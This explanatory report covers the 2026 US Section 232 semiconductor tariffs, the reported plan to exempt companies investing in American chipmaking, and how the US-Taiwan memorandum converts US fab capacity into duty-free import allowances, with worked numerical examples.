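# Exemptions from US chip tariffs for companies that invest in American chipmaking: the 2026 Trump administration plan

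## What do US chip tariffs cover today?

The United States charges a 25% tariff on a narrow class of imported artificial-intelligence (AI) chips. President Donald Trump imposed it in January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. His administration has also raised the prospect of a second, much broader tariff on chips and goods that contain them, with relief for companies that invest in American chipmaking. Under this relief, which officials call a tariff offset, a company that builds or produces in the United States would pay a lower tariff, or none, on its imports. As of 6 December 2026, only the narrow tariff was law.

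### Who pays a tariff, and how a president imposes one

Importers pay tariffs to US Customs and Border Protection when goods enter the country. A foreign manufacturer bears the cost only if it imports the goods itself or if its American customer negotiates a lower price. Otherwise the importer absorbs the tax or passes it on to buyers.

The chip tariff is an ad valorem duty, a percentage of the goods' value. On a processor board worth $30,000, a 25% duty comes to $7,500. If the same board arrives inside a server worth $300,000 and the duty applies to the whole server, it comes to $75,000. Much of the argument over chip tariffs is therefore about which article should be taxed.

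A Section 232 tariff starts with an investigation by the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary reports to the president on whether certain imports threaten national security, which includes the country's economic welfare as well as its defense, and recommends a response. If the president agrees that they do, he issues a proclamation stating what he will do. If he chooses a tariff, the proclamation also changes the schedule of product codes and rates that customs officers apply. According to the chip proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his report on 22 December 2025. Trump signed the proclamation on 14 January 2026, and the duty took effect the next day.

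A finding of a threat does not require the president to impose tariffs. He can negotiate with foreign governments first, and may take other steps if they reach no agreement within 180 days or the agreement proves ineffective. In October 2026, Trump found that imports of robots and industrial machinery posed a threat, but he ordered talks and kept tariffs as an option, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026). For chips, he combined some tariffs with negotiations.

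### How chips reach American buyers

Several kinds of company help produce a modern chip, often in different countries. A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A fabless company, such as Nvidia or AMD, designs chips and pays a foundry to make them. The best-known foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose Arizona fabs produce chips for Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm, according to AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona*. Other companies, such as the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix, design chips and run their own fabs.

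Once the wafer is finished, a packaging plant encloses the chips and adds the electrical connections to the rest of the device. Advanced packaging joins several finished chips into one unit, for instance by stacking memory chips. A packaging plant can cost far less than a fab. SK hynix is spending $4 billion on a packaging and research site in Indiana, while its subsidiary Solidigm had planned to spend about $45 billion on two memory fabs in upstate New York before it dropped them, as Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*. Both count as investment in American chipmaking in the everyday sense, but the government has published no rule on whether both should earn the same tariff relief.

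Most chips enter the United States inside finished products. A chip from a Taiwanese fab typically goes to an assembly plant elsewhere in Asia or in Mexico, where workers fit it into a phone, laptop or server, and US customs officers then classify the import as that device. Taiwanese chip companies told the news site udn, in *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* (November 2026), that they ship mainly to assemblers, so their customers usually have to deal with the tariff on the finished product. The companies said they had felt little direct effect from the previous year's tariffs. A tariff on loose chips alone would miss most of the trade, so Section 232 cases also deal with derivative products, meaning goods made with the taxed item. The January proclamation names chips, the machines that make them, and the derivatives of chips.

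### The proclamation of 14 January 2026

Lutnick based his finding of a threat largely on US dependence on foreign chips. The United States consumes roughly a quarter of the world's semiconductors and, by his department's count, "fully manufactures" only about 10% of the chips it requires. The word "fully" probably lowers that figure, since a chip made in an American fab but packaged in Taiwan would presumably not qualify, but the proclamation gives no method for the count. Lutnick also found that chips are essential to radar, missile guidance and other defense systems, and to all 16 sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure. Trump accepted these findings for the whole range of semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and derivative products.

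The tariff that he then imposed covers a tiny part of that range. It applies within three product codes, all of them for data-processing machines and their parts. None of the three is the code for integrated circuits as such, so the "chip tariff" in practice taxes boards and machines that carry a chip. The chip must also fall inside one of two technical bands, which the Federal Register text defines by memory bandwidth (how fast the chip exchanges data with its memory) and by a score called total processing performance:

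total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

Manufacturers' data sheets count one multiply-and-add as two operations, so in practice the score is the advertised speed times the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. The first band covers chips with scores between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second covers chips with scores between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200.

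The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* gives two examples of what the tariff covers, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to the makers' published specifications, the H200 scores about 15,800 with 4,800 gigabytes per second, and the MI325X scores about 20,900 with 6,000. Each band fits closely around one of these chips. Both bands also have a ceiling, so a faster chip can fall outside the tariff. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H200, scores around 36,000 and is not subject to this tariff.

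Even a chip inside the bands avoids the duty if the importer brings it in for an approved use. Trump listed seven:

- data centers in the United States, if the facility needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load dedicated to AI
- repairs or replacements carried out in the United States
- research and development in the United States
- startups, which the annex equates with "emerging growth companies" in securities law
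- consumer electronics outside data centers, from gaming to cars
- civil industrial uses outside data centers, such as factory robots
- the American public sector

The commerce secretary may exempt any other use that he thinks strengthens the US technology supply chain or the domestic manufacture of goods that contain chips. Trump also ruled out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. Since every listed exemption is for use inside the United States, the duty falls mainly on companies that import an H200 or its AMD counterpart and then ship it to a foreign buyer. It can also apply to a smaller American data center that fits none of the other exempt categories.

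In phase one of a two-phase plan, the government collects the narrow duty while it negotiates with chip-producing economies. For phase two, which would follow those talks, Lutnick recommended broader semiconductor tariffs at a "significant" rate and a "tariff offset program" for companies that invest in US chip production or in certain parts of its supply chain. That proposed program is the origin of the exemption that companies have been trying to anticipate since.

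The proclamation commits Trump to very little on phase two. Lutnick recommended it, but in the operative part Trump wrote only that he "may consider" significant tariffs and an accompanying offset program, depending on how the negotiations went. The White House also used "may" in its press summary, but added "in the near future". The proclamation does not set a rate for phase two or define investment. It required Lutnick and the US Trade Representative to update Trump on the talks within 90 days, by 14 April 2026. The president may act if he has no agreement after 180 days, a period that ended on 13 July. Neither date brought a broader tariff into force by itself.

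### How little phase one touches

Importers paid no meaningful amount of the new duty on the $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* for DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology trade publication. At 25%, the duty would have been about $35.8 billion.

Hsiao attributes the whole amount to the data-center exemption. That is probably too simple, because servers built around chips above or below the two bands never owed the duty, so they needed no exemption. It is hard to tell from the total how much went untaxed for each reason, but the split affects what removing the exemption would do. If Trump removed it and changed nothing else, the duty would start to apply to servers with H200s but not to those with B200s. To tax most of the trade, he would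 also have to widen the technical definition, which is much closer to phase two.

The exemption has been under review since the day it began. Trump ordered Lutnick to update him by 1 July 2026 on the market for chips in American data centers, so that he could decide whether to modify the tariff. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, wrote on 27 August that the Commerce Department had not published the update. No public version had been found by early December. Lutnick may still have met the deadline, because the order required him to inform the president but not to publish the update. The exemption stays in force until Trump changes it.

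The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in a June analysis cited by Stan that a 25% tariff on data centers would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. It also estimated that companies would cancel, delay or move abroad roughly $450 billion of planned capacity. The association speaks for large technology companies that would pay the tariff, so its figures are best read as the industry's negotiating position, but they give some idea of why the administration exempted data centers in phase one.

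### The position in December 2026

Chips are also subject to the general tariffs that the administration applies country by country. The administration has had to rebuild these under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 since February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Section 301 allows tariffs in response to unfair practices by foreign governments. A first set, over forced labor, has applied to 60 economies since 24 July, mostly at 10% or 12.5%. Mondaq's *From IEEPA To Section 301* (2026) notes that this set exempts goods already subject to Section 232 duties and that the government added chipmaking equipment to the exempt products.

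A second set of tariffs is only proposed. On 25 November the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) determined that 14 economies keep more factory capacity than market conditions would support, and it proposed tariffs ranging from 15% for the European Union to as much as 35% for Vietnam. Semiconductors are among the sectors behind the findings against China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, according to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). But the proposal exempts chips, along with servers, PCs, smartphones, storage and most chipmaking equipment, the Indian business newspaper Mint reported. Game consoles, televisions, printers and headphones are not exempt, so a console from Vietnam could face the full 35%, while a laptop would face no added tariff. China would face a tariff of up to 10% on the technology goods that are exempt for the other economies.

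USTR's proposed Section 301 tariffs include two separate exemptions. Crowell & Moring explains in *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) that the first excludes goods that already face Section 232 tariffs, including "semiconductor articles", for every economy except China. The January proclamation uses that term for the phase-one goods, so this exclusion alone would help very few importers. The second exempts ordinary chips and PCs through product lists attached to each economy's notice, and USTR has asked for comments on what to keep on those lists. Comments close on 5 January 2027 and a hearing opens on 25 January. The law firm Steptoe, in *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026), thinks the tariffs could start as early as January, which would leave less than a week after the hearing opens. Mint gives 11 March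 as the deadline for a final decision.

Phase two has no such timetable. Lutnick said in September that a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). On 26 November, udn reported that, according to Taiwan's cabinet, Washington had still not published the broader rate. On 4 December, Trump broke ground on TSMC's latest expansion in Phoenix and told the audience that "when you make your product in America, your tariff rate is zero" (Hindustan Times, *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion*). Afterwards he threatened companies that do not build in the United States with tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. Lee's 6 December article reports the threat but no order to carry it out.

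## What did the August 2026 reports say, and what has been confirmed?

Most of what companies believe about phase two comes from one news article. On 27 August 2026, Politico, a Washington news outlet, described the administration's deliberations based on interviews with eight unnamed people familiar with them. Other outlets repeated the account, but their reports are not additional evidence for it. On 2 September, Lutnick confirmed one part of the account on television. As of early December, no official had publicly confirmed the rest.

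### Politico's account

One approach under discussion would tax goods made with chips, such as laptops, game consoles and data-center servers, as well as the chips themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. Commerce officials had also indicated privately that January's exemptions for data centers, research, startups and consumer devices might not carry over. Importers owe no duty today on servers bound for large American data centers, but they would under this approach unless some form of relief applied.

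Lutnick preferred to grant relief through a duty-free allowance. A company could import a certain quantity of chips without paying the Section 232 tariff, and the quantity would depend on how much production it had pledged to set up in the United States. The company could therefore use the allowance before its American fab made any chips. Fabs take years to build, and an allowance based only on output would give a company little help while it was spending the most. But the government would be granting relief for factories that might never open.

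According to TrendForce's *Trump Reportedly Eyes Broad Chip Tariffs on End Products* (2026), Politico's sources also described separate tariff rates and import quotas for individual countries, with guidance for the major chipmakers in each. A Korean company and a Taiwanese company could then owe different duties even if their American factories were identical. It is unclear how a country's quota would interact with its companies' own allowances. If Samsung and SK hynix earned allowances that together exceeded South Korea's quota, someone would have to decide which company's chips were subject to the duty.

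The administration was also considering a phase-in period. It had not settled on a tariff rate, and the whole framework could still change substantially in the following weeks or months. Avcioglu (2026) reported for Turkey's Anadolu news agency that industry representatives had warned that broader tariffs could raise the cost of building data centers and slow investment in AI.

Some of these features are better sourced than others. The article drew on eight people, but Tom's Hardware attributes the allowance to four of them. Those four described what Lutnick favors, but under Section 232 Trump decides.

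### The White House reply and Lutnick's interview

A White House official told Reuters by email that any reporting about tariffs the administration had not officially announced was "baseless speculation", according to *US weighs a new round of tariffs on semiconductors, Politico reports*. This is a weak denial because it would apply equally to an accurate leak and an invented one. White House spokesman Kush Desai said that bringing chipmaking back to the United States was a "top priority" for Trump, which also does little to deny the report. Reuters said it could not immediately verify Politico's report. It also noted that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had said in May that he expected no imminent chip tariffs, although he thought duties were important for moving production to the United States. Greer's remark is compatible with Politico's account, which gave no start date.

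Lutnick said more on 2 September, when he appeared on CNBC. Asked to confirm that he favored linking foreign companies' tariff relief to investment in American chipmaking, he answered, "Yeah. It's exactly right," according to Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026). He promised a "targeted, thoughtful tariff policy", which he summed up as "if you build here, you don't pay", and said companies that did not build should expect to pay. He added that the main chipmakers already knew the tariffs were coming, according to *美 상무장관 "미국서 만들면 관세 없다"⋯반도체 관세 준비* (황, 2026) on the Korean site inews24. He gave no rate, start date or list of products.

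Lutnick said "exactly right" to a question about the link between tariff relief and investment, so his answer does not confirm the cap on duty-free imports, the country quotas or the tariff on laptops. The breadth of the tariff is also open to interpretation. He called the policy "targeted", while Law360 took him to mean a broad tariff with exemptions.

Lutnick's summary of the policy, "if you build here, you don't pay", has at least three possible meanings. The narrowest is that a company owes no tariff on chips it makes and sells in the United States, which is already true of any tariff because tariffs apply only to imports. The widest is that a company with an American factory could import everything else it makes duty-free. Politico's version lies in between, with the factory exempting a limited quantity of imports. Lutnick also said in the interview that "we will give you tariff relief",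 which fits a limited allowance better because relief can be partial.

He then named medicines as the model, saying the administration had given relief to drug companies that built in the United States and "did MFN". MFN means most-favored-nation pricing, a drug company's promise to charge Americans no more than patients pay in other wealthy countries. Nobody has reported an equivalent price promise for chips.

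The comparison also fits poorly with Politico's account. The medicine rules lower the tariff rate for a company with an approved plan to move production to the United States, whereas Politico described an allowance limited by quantity. A chipmaker with a small American plant and very large imports would prefer a lower rate on all its imports, since it would soon use up an allowance. A chipmaker whose imports fit within its allowance would prefer the allowance, unless the lower rate was zero. The administration could combine the two, but Lutnick did not say whether it would.

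### From a full exemption to a limited allowance

Trump's first version of the exemption did not limit how many chips it covered. On 6 August 2025, at an Oval Office event with Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, he announced a tariff of "approximately 100%" on chips, but said that "if you're building in the United States of America, there's no charge," according to the Associated Press (2025). The promise also covered companies that had only committed to build. Apple, which designs chips but owns no fabs, pledged another $100 billion of American investment at the time.

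It was unclear how much a company had to build to be exempt. The electronics news site Evertiq (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Samsung and SK hynix would probably both be exempt. Samsung already ran a fab in Texas, but SK hynix had no American fab and did not break ground on its Indiana packaging plant until 27 August 2026, the day Politico's article appeared. If SK hynix qualified in August 2025, it was largely because of what it planned to build.

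Evertiq pointed out that Trump had announced the 100% tariff but issued no formal order, and that the government expected the findings of its national security review by the middle of that month. Lutnick did not send Trump the report until 22 December.

In September 2025 the press described two more detailed ideas. Under the first, the Commerce Department would estimate the value of the chips in an imported device and charge a percentage of that value, three people told Reuters (*Trump mulls tariffs on foreign electronics based on number of chips*, 2025). At a 25% rate, the duty on a $1,000 laptop containing $200 worth of chips would be $50, compared with $250 if the rate applied to the whole laptop. The drawback is that somebody would have to work out what the chips in each model are worth. The accounts of Politico's 2026 article do not specify whether a tariff on laptops would apply to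 the value of the chips or of the whole laptop.

The second idea would tie a company's tariff relief to the output of its US factories, so having a factory would no longer be enough. The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was considering a one-to-one rule, under which a chipmaker would have to produce as many chips in the United States as its customers imported, or pay a tariff.

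As a simplified example, suppose a company imports 10 million chips a year at $100 each and makes 2 million in an American fab. If the tariff were 25%, it would owe $250 million a year with no exemption. Under Trump's August promise, it would owe nothing. If each chip it made in America exempted one imported chip, it would owe duty on the remaining 8 million, or $200 million.

The two versions also give the company different incentives to expand. Under the August promise, it would pay no duty once it qualified, so doubling its American output would bring no further relief. Under the one-to-one version, making another 2 million chips in America would save it $50 million a year in duty, even if its imports stayed the same. A government that wants large factories therefore has reason to prefer an allowance that grows with output, while chipmakers have reason to prefer the full exemption.

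Neither idea became law that autumn. By November, officials were saying that the chip tariff would probably be delayed, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s semiconductor tariff plan likely delayed, officials say*. Inflation was above the Federal Reserve's target, and Trump was trying to preserve a trade truce with China, which makes both chips and the devices that contain them. A broad tariff would have added to inflation and strained the truce.

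Relief for investors first appeared in a legal document on 14 January 2026, when Trump's proclamation mentioned the tariff offset program that Lutnick had recommended but gave no formula for the relief. The Commerce Department had not published the report behind the recommendation, according to *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (Okun, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Foley Hoag.

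A formula appeared the next day in the agreement with Taiwan, which sets Taiwanese companies' duty-free allowances as a multiple of the capacity they are adding in the United States, with a higher multiple during construction. The plan Politico described in August looks much like an extension of that agreement to other countries, since both limit duty-free imports and count capacity that has not been built yet. The report is easier to believe because the government had already negotiated this kind of arrangement once, but the similarity does not show that other countries would get the same multiples.

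### September to December 2026

South Korea had the most reason to worry about such an extension. In early September its government confirmed that it was discussing chip investment with Washington, according to The News International's *US chip tariffs risk South Korea standoff* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in DIGITIMES's *US chip tariffs raise stakes for Samsung, SK Hynix's US memory plans* that the discussions were part of wider negotiations between the two countries.

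By October, Korean government sources were describing US pressure for additional investment, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Planned U.S. chip tariffs to tie exemptions to local production*. They said this was separate from a $200 billion investment package that the two governments were already discussing. One source called chips "a strategic industry for us as well". The newspaper said further demands could go beyond what the two countries' presidents had agreed.

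The same article contains the clearest prediction that Washington will apply the Taiwan formula to South Korea and other countries. The prediction seems to be the newspaper's own, however, since it quotes the government sources only on investment pressure. Another Korean reporter, 이 (2026), in *"미국에 더 지어야 관세 면제"···TSMC식 압박에 K-반도체 딜레마*, treated the extension as a possibility and wrote that Korean companies would then find it hard to avoid high tariffs without greatly expanding their American investment. By contrast, in August 2025 both Samsung and SK hynix expected their existing or planned plants to exempt them from a 100% tariff.

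In late November the administration largely exempted chips and computers from its proposed Section 301 tariffs. Mint took this as further evidence that the administration treats technology companies more gently than other businesses. udn was less reassured and called Section 232 the Taiwanese chip industry's next big test. Both readings are plausible, because the administration would have good reason to exempt chips from the Section 301 tariffs whether it planned to tax them under Section 232 or no longer wanted to tax them at all. Taiwan's cabinet said that it had secured a 15% ceiling on tariffs for chips beyond the duty-free allowance, and that if the US set a lower rate, Taiwan would receive it.

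On 4 December, at TSMC's Arizona site, Trump promised a zero tariff rate to companies that make their product in America, but he gave no rule. It is unclear what "product" means for a chipmaker. TrendForce, citing Taiwanese press coverage, noted that a tariff on finished goods from Asian assembly plants could hurt chipmakers even if their chips are exempt. Those plants could also put a chip from an Arizona fab into a laptop, and the importer might then owe duty on the laptop.

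The event also showed why an allowance based on pledges would need careful definitions. Trump put TSMC's investment in Arizona at $365 billion. A company spokesperson said the figure was still $265 billion, including the $100 billion TSMC had announced in July, according to The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*. If Commerce based the allowance on dollars pledged, it would have to settle such disagreements before customs officers could apply it. Pledged production capacity would be a better basis because it is closer to what the policy is meant to increase, but Commerce would still have to check that the factory got built.

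### Confirmed, reported and unknown

The table shows the evidence as of early December 2026. "Confirmed" means an official has said it publicly. None of these phase-two features is law.

| Feature of the plan | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A further chip tariff is in preparation | Confirmed | Lutnick on CNBC, 2 September (Yonhap) |
| Companies that build in the United States get relief | Confirmed | Lutnick, 2 September; Trump, 4 December |
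| The medicine rules are the general model | Confirmed | Lutnick, 2 September |
| The tariff extends to laptops, consoles and servers | Reported | Politico, 27 August |
| Pledged US production sets a duty-free allowance | Reported; agreed with Taiwan only | Politico, citing four people (Tom's Hardware) |
| Countries get separate rates and quotas | Reported | Politico (Avcioglu) |
| January's exemptions may end | Reported | Politico (Tom's Hardware) |
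| The tariff phases in over time | Reported | Politico (Reuters) |
| General tariff rate and start date | Unknown | No official figure or date |
| Whether duty applies to a whole device or only its chips | Unknown | Reuters described a chip-content tariff in 2025 |
| Which investments count, and how Commerce would measure them | Unknown | No published rule |

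## How would a US factory turn into duty-free imports?

The US government has published only one formula for converting chip factories into tariff relief, which it agreed with Taiwan on 15 January 2026, the day after Trump signed the chip proclamation. A Taiwanese company that adds chipmaking capacity in the United States would receive a duty-free allowance of 2.5 times that capacity during construction and 1.5 times afterwards. The two governments have announced these multiples, but not the rules for measuring capacity or for deciding who may use the allowance.

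### The memorandum with Taiwan

The United States and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic ties, so their representative offices signed the deal as a memorandum of understanding on investment. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan is to back further investment with credit guarantees. In return, the United States promised lower Section 232 tariffs on several kinds of goods, including chips if it imposes broader tariffs on them.

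The U.S. Department of Commerce's fact sheet *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* is the main official American account of the chip terms. During "the approved construction period", a company building new US capacity may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. It pays a lower, "preferential" rate on imports above that amount. After completing the project, it may import 1.5 times its new capacity duty-free.

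These terms are an agreement with another government, not US law. *Cabinet to seek cross-party support for U.S. trade pact, MOU* (Lai and Huang, 2026) described the memorandum as nonbinding. The operative text was still unpublished when the consultancy BowerGroupAsia analyzed the deal in *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand*. On 4 December a Taiwanese legislator complained that parliament had not received it, according to UDN's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅*. Much of what is publicly known about the chip terms therefore comes from the American fact sheet and remarks by Taiwanese officials, which do not always match.

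Washington has already carried out other parts of the memorandum. In May it cut the Section 232 tariffs on Taiwanese car parts and wood products and removed some metal tariffs from aircraft parts, through the U.S. Department of Commerce and USTR's notice *Implementing Certain Tariff-Related Elements of a Trade and Security Agreement* (2026). The Taipei Times pointed out that none of these changes covered semiconductors. This is unsurprising, since there was no broad chip tariff to reduce. A September 2025 executive order had authorized the two agencies to implement such agreements by amending the tariff schedule, and they could presumably add the chip terms the same way.

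The formula probably gives no relief from the phase-one tariff on AI chips, because the fact sheet limits it to "future" Section 232 duties. In January, udn reported that Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice premier and lead negotiator, also described phase one as separate and said the terms were written for the broader tariff expected in phase two.

### From capacity to allowance

Cheng gave two conditions for using the allowance. The United States must have formally set the tariff, and the company must have submitted a specific investment plan. The relief would then apply company by company. Once the Commerce Department had approved a construction period, the calculation would be short:

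allowance during construction = 2.5 × planned new US capacity

allowance after completion = 1.5 × completed new US capacity

A hypothetical company building an American fab with a planned capacity of 30,000 wafers a month may import 75,000 wafers' worth of chips a month duty-free during construction. When the fab is finished, the monthly allowance drops to 45,000. The company can then also sell 30,000 wafers' worth of chips a month from the fab, which owe no tariff because they aren't imported. Its tariff-free supply therefore stays at 75,000 a month, as long as the fab runs at full capacity and sells everything in the United States.

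The cut from 2.5 to 1.5 is therefore less severe than it looks. Suppose the company's American customers need 100,000 wafers' worth of chips a month. During construction, the company imports all of them, and 25,000 exceed the allowance. Once the new fab is running, it supplies 30,000 and the company imports the other 70,000. The allowance has also fallen by 30,000, so 25,000 still exceed it.

This balance depends on the fab running at full capacity. The fact sheet bases the later allowance on capacity, but The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* describes it as 1.5 times actual US production. The table shows the difference for the invented company if its fab runs at 60% of capacity.

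| Stage (wafers a month) | Made in the US | Duty-free imports | Total free of tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Finished and full | 30,000 | 45,000 | 75,000 |
| Finished, 60% full, allowance set by capacity | 18,000 | 45,000 | 63,000 |
| Finished, 60% full, allowance set by output | 18,000 | 27,000 | 45,000 |

If the allowance is based on output, a company loses 2.5 wafers of tariff-free supply for every wafer its fab fails to make. That would give the company a strong reason to keep its American fab busy, but it would also cut its relief during a slump, when it could least afford the duty. An allowance based on capacity is more predictable, but a company could earn it with idle machines.

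The date of completion also matters, because a new fab starts with a small output and takes time to fill. If the invented company lost the higher multiple when its building was finished and it was making only 5,000 wafers a month, its tariff-free supply would fall from 75,000 to 50,000 and recover only as production grew. The fact sheet applies the lower multiple to "completed" projects. A Taiwanese summary of the memorandum, in UDN's *美半導體關稅再起 經濟部長：赴美投資可享2.5倍豁免配額*, puts the change at the start of mass production, which would come later and leave a smaller gap. Under either definition, a company would have reason to keep a project officially under construction as long as possible. The word "approved" suggests that Commerce would set the end date.

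A company with a large site could always keep some capacity at the higher multiple of 2.5 by starting a new fab whenever one opened. If it had finished one fab of 30,000 wafers a month and was building another of the same size, its allowance would presumably be 45,000 for the first and 75,000 for the second, or 120,000 in total. The government may well want companies to keep building in this way, provided that they finish the fabs they start.

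Packaging could also reduce the company's tariff-free supply. Some chips made in American fabs go to Asia for packaging and come back as imports. If these counted against the allowance, and the invented company sent all 30,000 of its American wafers abroad, they would use up two-thirds of the 45,000. That would leave 15,000 for chips from its foreign fabs, and its total tariff-free supply would be 45,000. Neither government has explained how it would treat these chips.

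After completion, a company could import 1.5 times its American capacity duty-free. If that capacity equaled 40% of its US sales, it could import the other 60% and owe no Section 232 duty on its chips. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein, applied similar reasoning to TSMC and concluded that all its exports from Taiwan would be free of the tariff once 40% of its capacity was in the United States, according to The Decoder. Lutnick's stated goal is also to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America, though the match may be a coincidence.

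A company such as TSMC would need less than Li's threshold because it also sells outside the United States. If half of its chips went to American buyers, having 20% of its worldwide capacity in the United States would be enough. Taiwan's economy ministry projects a similar share for the most advanced chips, with about 80% of capacity in Taiwan and about 20% in the United States in 2036, BowerGroupAsia reported. Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin said Lutnick's 40% will not happen even under the agreement, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026). A Taiwanese chipmaker could thus escape most of the tariff without meeting Lutnick's goal.

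### What counts as capacity

Capacity is a rate, such as wafers per month, but the fact sheet gives no period for the allowance. The invented example assumes both multiples apply to monthly imports. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Taiwan trades U.S. investment for tariff relief, setting precedent for Korea’s chipmakers* (2026) gives a different example, in which a company building a fab for 1 million wafers could import 2.5 million "during construction" and then 1.5 million "annually". Read literally, the 2.5 million is the total for the whole construction period.

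Under that reading, the allowance would rise when the fab opened instead of falling. A fab for 30,000 wafers a month makes 360,000 a year, and 2.5 times that is 900,000. Spread over four years of construction, that is 18,750 a month, a quarter of the 75,000 in the example. The allowance would then more than double when the fab opened. The monthly reading is more likely, because the newspaper writes that the allowance "falls" on completion and, according to the fact sheet, companies will "still" be able to import 1.5 times their capacity. But a company deciding when to build would want the period stated in writing.

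It is also unclear what unit the government would count. In September, Kung gave the example of a company that invests in capacity of 100 and gets an allowance of 250, but he didn't specify a unit. *Taiwan says it will lead ‘democratic’ high-tech supply chain with US* (Free Malaysia Today, January 2026) refers to "semiconductors and wafers". The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN described the allowance in September as 2.5 times the amount invested, which would make it a sum of money. This may just be loose wording, since UDN quoted the same minister as applying the multiple to capacity. The American fact sheet also uses capacity. If the allowance did depend on the amount invested, a company would earn more relief from an expensive fab than from a cheap one with the same output.

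Wafers are the usual measure of a fab's capacity, but they differ widely in value. Suppose, again with invented prices, that a wafer of older chips is worth $3,000 and a wafer of advanced chips $20,000. A company finishes an American fab that makes 30,000 of the older wafers a month, worth $90 million. If the government counts wafers and treats all types alike, the company may import 45,000 advanced wafers duty-free, worth $900 million. If it counts dollars, the company may import $135 million worth, or 6,750 advanced wafers.

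Counting individual chips would distort the result even more. A 300-millimeter wafer fits about 60 of the largest AI processors, or more than 10,000 chips of five square millimeters each. A fab making simple power chips could earn an allowance large enough to cover every AI processor the country imports. The government could prevent this by setting a separate allowance for each type of chip. It would then have to define the types and revise them as technology changed, and a company whose American fab made one type would get no allowance for importing the others. A dollar-based allowance avoids these categories, but chips that move between factories of the same company have no open-market price, so someone would have to assign them a value.

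It is also unclear whether packaging plants would count. TSMC's planned $265 billion investment covers 12 American facilities, including fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The fact sheet on the Taiwan deal refers to "semiconductor capacity" and "chip production projects", and a packaging plant could fit either phrase. If packaging counts, the same chip might be counted twice, once when a fab makes it and again when a nearby plant packages it. If it doesn't, a company would earn no exemption for building a US packaging plant, even though many American wafers now go to Asia for that step.

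It is unclear whether investment that predates the deal can earn an allowance. Hunnicutt reported in *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal* that, according to Lutnick, the $250 billion includes $100 billion that TSMC had committed in 2025. Focus Taiwan wrote the next day that it was not clear whether TSMC's earlier pledges, $165 billion in all, were part of the total. Even if they were, a project can count toward Taiwan's investment pledge without earning its owner an allowance. The fact sheet grants the allowance for "new" capacity but does not give a date from which capacity is new. TSMC's first Arizona fab was already making chips when the two sides signed. If it counts, TSMC would have an allowance from the first day of the tariff without building anything more.

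Taiwan's $250 billion pledge is also broader than the formula because it includes investment by companies that assemble electronics and AI servers. The formula rewards semiconductor capacity, so a Taiwanese company that builds a server factory in Texas would help its government meet the pledge but, on the published wording, would earn no allowance of its own.

### Chips inside servers

Taiwan and the United States describe the scope of the allowance differently. Cheng said it covers chips and their derivative products, according to udn. The American fact sheet mentions only semiconductors. In its *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, USTR says the memorandum promises preferential treatment in the investigation of "semiconductors and semiconductor manufacturing equipment", and it also leaves out derivative products. The omission may only be shorthand, since the investigation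 covered derivatives too. But a great deal of money depends on whether the allowance includes them, because Hsiao reported that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the United States in six months.

If servers are included, customs officers need a way to subtract them from an allowance measured in wafers. In a server with eight of the largest AI processors, those processors use about 13% of a wafer, before allowing for defective chips. The server also holds memory and other chips, often from different makers. TSMC's allowance might cover the processors, but the memory would have to be subtracted from SK hynix's or Samsung's allowance, if either company had one.

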